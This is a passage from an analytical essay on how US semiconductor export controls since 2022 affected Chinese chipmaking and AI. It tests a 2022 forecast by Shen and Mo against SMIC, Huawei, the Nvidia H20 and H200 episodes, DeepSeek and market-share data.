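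Fuller, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at Copenhagen Business School, attributes SMIC's success to loose American licensing. He says the Commerce Department approved many equipment sales that its own rules should have stopped. He also says that SMIC ordered machines in the name of its older factories when only its advanced plant in Shanghai could plausibly use them, and that intermediaries bought spare parts for the same plant. His claim about the licences relies on one source close to American toolmakers, though sales figures support it. CSIS's sources describe generous licensing until August 2021 and then refusals for SMIC's most advanced plants. Fuller and CSIS's sources disagree on the timing but agree that SMIC makes its 7-nanometre chips with American machines.

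By Fuller's account, therefore, the Mate 60 Pro does not show that Chinese tools had replaced foreign ones. Bans may still protect Chinese suppliers, and some of his own figures support that idea. Chinese toolmakers received 8.5% of what Chinese contract chipmakers spent on deposition equipment in 2020 and 25% in the first ten months of 2022. At GTA, a state-controlled maker of older chips, Chinese companies won more than 80% of etching orders in those ten months. Fuller also expected chipmakers to lose interest in local tools if loose licensing became normal. On that view, American leniency kept SMIC's factory running and also took customers away from Chinese toolmakers.

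Fuller found that US officials treated the memory maker YMTC much more strictly than SMIC. YMTC had to give up plans for a 232-layer storage chip, at least for a time. By November 2026 it was aiming for 70% domestic tools (Li, 2026, *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*), but it still needed foreign ones for its most advanced memory. This suggests that strict controls speed up substitution but also cause a delay. However, YMTC is only one company, and more than 800 of its staff had been working to remove American suppliers since about 2019.

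### The subsidies that came before the controls

China was subsidising chips long before 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, in 2014 and made chips a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. CSIS puts the government's total support at more than $100 billion. Some of the growth that Shen and Mo predicted would therefore have happened without new American controls.

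The spending did change direction. According to Fuller, the first round of the Big Fund went mostly to factories, while the second gave significant sums to equipment makers. In August 2020 the government added tax breaks for equipment makers. These changes came after the US actions against the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019, so they may well be a response to American pressure, but not to the 2022 measures.

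It is also hard to use subsidies to get a factory manager to install an unproven machine, since a bad one can ruin a whole production line. Lu Feng complained that chip companies still did not buy from each other, even though their industry had received at least as much state support as electric vehicles. The US bans gave them a reason to start. Shen and Mo's argument is more credible as a smaller claim, that the bans made an existing programme work better by bringing it customers. The earlier subsidies do not contradict this argument, because Shen and Mo had named industrial policy as one of China's strengths.

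### China's share of its own chips and tools

The clearest gains are in AI chips. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports estimates by the research firm IDC of the two companies' shares of China's data-centre market in the first half of 2026. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) adds IDC's figures for Alibaba's chip unit (7%), Cambricon (5%), Baidu's Kunlunxin (4%) and Hygon (3%). Together with Huawei, these four held 47%. Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. By these numbers, Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 and Huawei's rose by at most 270,000, roughly half as many.

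These figures count chips, not computing power, and a Chinese chip usually provides less of it than one of Nvidia's best. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, finds that Nvidia still leads in training the most advanced models. Beijing also discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips, which contributed to the shift, so the US controls were not its only cause.

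Replacement has been slower for chipmaking tools. Chinese tools made up 35% of the equipment installed at local fabs in 2025, up from about 25% a year earlier, according to Wang (2026) in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*. By value, they made up only about 23% of new purchases, according to a Chinese research firm cited by 이 (2026) in *중 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*. The gap probably means that fabs still buy their most expensive machines abroad.

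Chinese companies' share of the world market in 2025 was 12.6% for polishing machines, 10.2% for etching and cleaning, 9.8% for deposition and 0.2% for lithography, according to Dohmen and Feldgoise's analysis for Georgetown University, *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026). The Shanghai company SMEE said in November 2026 that its new lithography systems for chip factories were entering volume production, with more than 90% of key components from China, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). This claim calls for some caution, because Fuller noted in 2023 that years of reported breakthroughs at SMEE had not led to mass production of a single machine.

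Higher sales have not brought toolmakers as much money for research as the argument suggests. In *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*, Hsiao (2026) examined the accounts of ten listed companies for the first half of 2026. Nine increased their revenue, by between 13.9% and 49.1%, but gross margins mostly did not rise. The two largest jumps in profit came mainly from items unrelated to selling equipment.

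### LogicFolding

On 25 May 2026 Huawei's semiconductor chief, He Tingbo, announced LogicFolding, a design method that arranges a chip's internal wiring in three dimensions rather than two. This makes the chip denser and faster without EUV machines. He Tingbo said Huawei would make 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) notes that TSMC plans to mass-produce that generation in 2028 and puts Huawei's current lag at about five years. Huawei would still be three years behind if it met its target, which is uncertain.

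He Tingbo traced the method back six years, to when US controls stopped Huawei from improving its chips in the usual way. This account directly supports Shen and Mo's view that bans would force China to develop its own technology, although it comes from an executive promoting a product.

The first chip of this kind, the Kirin 9050 Pro, went on sale in October in the Mate 90 series. Huawei said its top models performed 31% better overall than the previous generation. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* reports impressive results from an independent examination. Lee's *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (2026) reports that an earlier flagship chip was denser than its predecessors but much less power-efficient than foreign rivals.

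LogicFolding also needs more silicon wafers, and China has few factories that can process them at this level. AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026) quotes Richard Yu, head of Huawei's consumer business, as saying that advanced capacity "remains very limited in China" and that phones and Ascend AI chips compete for it. Huawei now has the customers that Shen and Mo predicted, but in September its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said it could not make enough Ascend 950 chips to meet domestic demand.

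## Comments after October 2022 and the effect on Chinese AI

The 2022 report forecast that Chinese industry would face "real obstacles" at first, and that the United States could pull ahead in AI while China repaired the damage. In des Garets Geddes's translation, Shen and Mo call an American lead "far from being a given", because it would also require effective domestic policies in the United States.

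Shen seems to have returned to chips only occasionally since then. Searches have found two articles from 2023 that touch on them and a 2025 interview about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

### The article of February 2023

The most substantial of the three is Shen's *构建数字时代的国际政治经济新秩序*, an article on building a new international order for the digital age. It appeared in a Chinese academic journal in late February 2023, more than four months after the October 2022 controls. Mo contributed to it, according to a note. Only a few paragraphs are about chips. Shen describes the Biden administration as using semiconductors to cut China off from foreign technology for making advanced chips. That description fits the October 2022 controls, but he does not discuss them in any detail.

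Shen repeats the argument about securitisation and adds a geographical reason for it. The factories that make the world's most advanced chips are in a part of East Asia that the United States treats as a strategic foothold. According to Shen, this feeds American fears that someone could interrupt the supply of chips and that the United States could lose its position in the region. He argues that these fears led Washington to turn an economic and technological contest into a political and security one. This explanation is more specific than the 2022 report, which mostly described a general anxiety about China. It also makes the anxiety easier to understand, since a country that depends on factories in Taiwan has a practical reason to worry about them.

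The 2022 report had predicted that American pressure would force China to build a more solid industrial base, but in 2023 Shen was more cautious about the long-term effect and presented China's success as conditional. He wrote that decoupling can put a competitor's core industries under great pressure in the short term, and that the United States may later lose its best leverage if the competitor makes a leap in research, production and the surrounding industry. He attributed this view to American research organisations, including RAND and the Center for a New American Security, so the condition may be partly theirs.

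He is much less cautious elsewhere in the article, where he claims that most attempts by the established powers to shut rivals out of digital technology have met serious setbacks or are close to failing. This claim covers internet policy and telecoms as well as chips, and he supports it with no evidence about chip production.

Shen's view of US allies did not change after the Netherlands and Japan agreed in late January 2023 to join the controls. He cites an American article of 30 December 2022 arguing that US controls would fail without a coalition of allies. He was still writing in mid-February, since he cites a speech from the 15th, but he does not mention the Dutch and Japanese agreement. He warns that the United States may face resistance from its allies if it goes too far.

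He also cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that American chip suppliers would lose 18 percentage points of world market share and 37% of their revenue under a complete ban on sales to Chinese technology companies. The United States has never imposed a ban that broad, so later events do not test the estimate directly, but they do show how much it depended on demand elsewhere staying the same. Nvidia's revenue rose from $27 billion in the year ending January 2023 to about $130 billion two years later, while the controls remained in force.

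Shen praises China for responding patiently. He says it had imposed fewer sanctions than the United States and had penalised only companies and politicians that crossed its red lines on Taiwan. The 2022 report had recommended using the Chinese market as a weapon when necessary. The two positions are compatible, but the praise was out of date within three months, when China restricted purchases from Micron.

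The article also covers ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released the previous November. Shen calls it a huge breakthrough in the uses of AI and notes that it needed enough money to pay for software, hardware and people. He then discusses its social effects and the risk of a wider digital divide. He does not ask whether Chinese companies could buy the hardware for a rival, an obvious question for someone who had forecast an American window in AI.

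### Germany and DeepSeek

Shen's next known comment that touches on chips is *中德需共同解决数字互信问题*, an opinion piece on digital trust between China and Germany published on 28 September 2023. He argues that German politicians stretch the idea of national security to obstruct Chinese companies, while China treats German technology according to facts and law. As an example of how well German companies do in China, he says that Infineon, a German maker of car chips, earned 37% of its 2022 revenue in Greater China. On decoupling, he cites an estimate by the Ifo Institute, a German economic research body, that Germany would lose 10% of its GDP if its supply chains moved home from China.

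Here Shen applies the 2022 report's argument about the pull of the Chinese market to another American ally. Infineon is a convenient example because it mostly makes older kinds of chip that the US controls do not restrict. Shen does not mention the Mate 60 Pro, which had gone on sale a month earlier.

On 1 February 2025 CGTN interviewed Shen about DeepSeek, whose latest model had just upset American stock markets. According to CGTN's *Expert: DeepSeek breaks technological hegemony* (2025), he commented on the model's competitiveness and on claims by US officials that it used stolen American technology and data. The headline is consistent with the doubts in the 2022 report that the United States could keep its technological dominance, but the wording is CGTN's and is not evidence that Shen thought the chip controls had failed.

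That interview is the latest statement by Shen found, and searches for his views on Nvidia's H20 chip turned up nothing. The events below therefore test the 2022 report but don't show what Shen thinks now.

### Washington sells the H20 and Beijing turns it down

The H20, Nvidia's slower chip for China, scores 2,368 on the processing measure, about half the level that required a licence, and its density is low enough to pass the density test. But its memory supplies data faster than the far more powerful H100's. This makes the H20 useful for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued in spring 2025 that the US government should stop H20 shipments and write a new rule for inference chips.

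The government acted at almost the same time. Trivium China's *US slaps export control restrictions on Nvidia H20 chips* (2025) reports that Nvidia disclosed a new licence requirement on 15 April and expected to write off $5.5 billion of stock and commitments. Three months later the Trump administration reversed the decision. According to Asia Times, Jensen Huang announced the return of the H20 on a visit to China on 15 July and said he hoped to sell better chips there too. In August the government agreed to license the sales in return for 15% of the revenue. Lennart Heim of RAND and the historian Chris Miller discussed this arrangement on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*.

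*Back to the Future*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, interprets the decision as an attempt to return to the US policy before October 2022 of trying to keep China dependent on American technology. Rhodium doubted that this could work, because Beijing had become much more determined to do without that technology.

Beijing's reaction supported that doubt. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had a "backdoor", a hidden way around its security (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). Nvidia denied that it did. A state media article then said the chip was not environmentally friendly, advanced or safe, and concluded that buyers "have the option not to buy it" (The Standard, *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*). From August, Chinese officials discouraged companies from ordering the H20. *China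 Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* attributes this to worry about American control over China's supply of advanced processors.

In their 2022 report, Shen and Mo thought it ironic that "the US government, rather than the Chinese government" was removing American competitors from the Chinese market. Events in the summer of 2025 complicate this point, because Washington wanted Nvidia to sell to China and Beijing discouraged customers from buying.

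The refusal is good evidence that Chinese officials agreed with Shen and Mo about the benefits of protection, since they were willing to give up useful chips to get them. It also means that the later growth of Chinese chipmakers is not simply an unintended result of American bans. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, notes that China tends to restrict foreign companies once its own become more capable. If that is right, Beijing might eventually have forced Nvidia out of the market anyway, and the American controls only made it happen sooner. The refusal may also have been a bargaining move, because Washington soon offered something better.

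Beijing's stated reason was security, and it gave up efficiency for it. Shen and Mo had criticised the United States for the same choice.

### The H200 and chips outside China

In January 2026 the US government conditionally allowed sales to China of the H200, which scores nearly seven times as high as the H20 on the processing measure. The Commerce Department would consider licences case by case, an independent laboratory had to test the chips, and sales to China could not exceed half of those to American customers. Within days, Chinese customs officials had reportedly told import agents that the H200 could not enter the country.

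Beijing later softened its position. Huang announced that China had approved purchases by several Chinese companies, and Nvidia restarted production. Fu Fangjian, a finance professor quoted by Singapore Management University, linked the restart to trade talks in Paris and expected that the approved buyers were not involved in the military industry. Fu pointed out that a sale now needs permission from both the US and Chinese governments.

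It is unclear how many H200s have arrived. Nvidia still held about a third of China's data-centre market in the first half of 2026, so neither government has completely shut it out, though between them they have greatly reduced its sales.

Chinese companies also use chips that never enter China. They can buy them through subsidiaries abroad or rent compute from foreign data centres. In 2026 the US government tightened its rules on sales to the overseas units of companies headquartered in China. Its earlier policy had left this route open for about a year. An industry source told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips may have gone through it, according to a Global Times report carried by CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body. If this one person's estimate is even roughly correct, shipments to China alone considerably understate the compute that Chinese companies had.

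In the same report, Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, objected that the rule treats companies differently merely because of where they are headquartered. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, saw it as part of a pattern of tightening. Shen and Mo had predicted such a pattern, though this step, like the 2023 package, also closed a gap in the rules.

Reports from November 2026 describe a further US rule on data centres in five countries that rent compute to Chinese companies, though the reports differ on the rule's date. Renting chips is harder to control than selling them, because the chips stay where they are and several contracts can separate the customer from the owner.

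### How far the controls slowed Chinese AI

Chinese AI has advanced a great deal since 2022, but this does not show that the controls had no effect, because Chinese companies might have advanced faster with more chips. An American lead also does not prove that the controls caused it. For example, OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 controls, far too soon for them to have held back a Chinese competitor.

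DeepSeek is the most common example used against the controls. It released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and a week later its app had overtaken ChatGPT on the iPhone, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. DeepSeek had trained the model underlying R1 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which were legal to sell in China until October 2023. R1 therefore shows that a skilled Chinese team could do a lot with slightly weakened American chips, but it is weak evidence of how the same team would have done under the stricter rules that followed, or with only Chinese chips.

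The Institute for Progress quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Liang had some reason to stress the obstacles, since they make DeepSeek's results more impressive, but a company rarely gains by telling customers it is short of equipment. CSIS concluded that the controls could slow and disrupt Chinese AI but not stop it.

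There is also evidence of a chip shortage after training, when companies put a model to use. In June 2025, two months after the new licence rule for the H20, *DeepSeek's Progress Stalled by U.S. Export Controls* (Liu and Osawa, 2025) reported that employees of large Chinese cloud companies thought customers might adopt DeepSeek's next model, R2, less quickly and less widely than R1 because China did not have enough Nvidia chips. This was a forecast by people who wanted more chips, but it describes an effect that tests of a model's ability don't measure, since a company can train an excellent model and still lack the chips to serve everyone who wants to use it. Huawei admitted in September 2026 that it could not make enough AI chips for the domestic market, which suggests that the shortage has lasted.

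Nvidia takes the opposite view. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn’t stop China’s AI progress* quotes the company as saying that the H20 controls "didn’t slow China" and only held back American economic and technological leadership. Nvidia loses sales under the controls, so its claim needs independent support. The H20 ban is also a poor test of whether controls slow Chinese AI, because it lasted about three months and Chinese companies could keep using the chips they already had.

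Some researchers with less at stake think the controls work against American interests in the long run. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* argues that a shortage of American chips will push China to develop and use its own, which would weaken American leadership in AI. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* similarly finds that the restrictions sped up Chinese investment and may have reduced American companies' income for research. These findings are close to what Shen and Mo predicted, and are compatible with the real delay they expected in the meantime.

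At the end of 2026, the gap between Chinese and American models is fairly small. The best Chinese models are some months behind the strongest American ones on the market, and American laboratories have better models they have not released. China leads in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

A lag of some months is shorter than many supporters of the controls hoped for, but it does not show how much the controls contributed to it. Measuring that would require knowing how Chinese companies would have done with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips, which nobody has observed since 2022. The best available evidence is the testimony about shortages, which suggests that the controls hurt Chinese companies but does not establish how many months they added to the lag.

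The United States has kept its lead in AI for longer than the 2022 report's doubts about American policy would suggest. Shen and Mo had argued that the lead depended on whether the US government could guide a large industry. But private companies such as OpenAI and Nvidia did most of the work, and they needed less guidance than chip factories did. Shen wrote in his February 2023 article that companies have an unmatched advantage in driving innovation, but he did not apply this to the earlier forecast.
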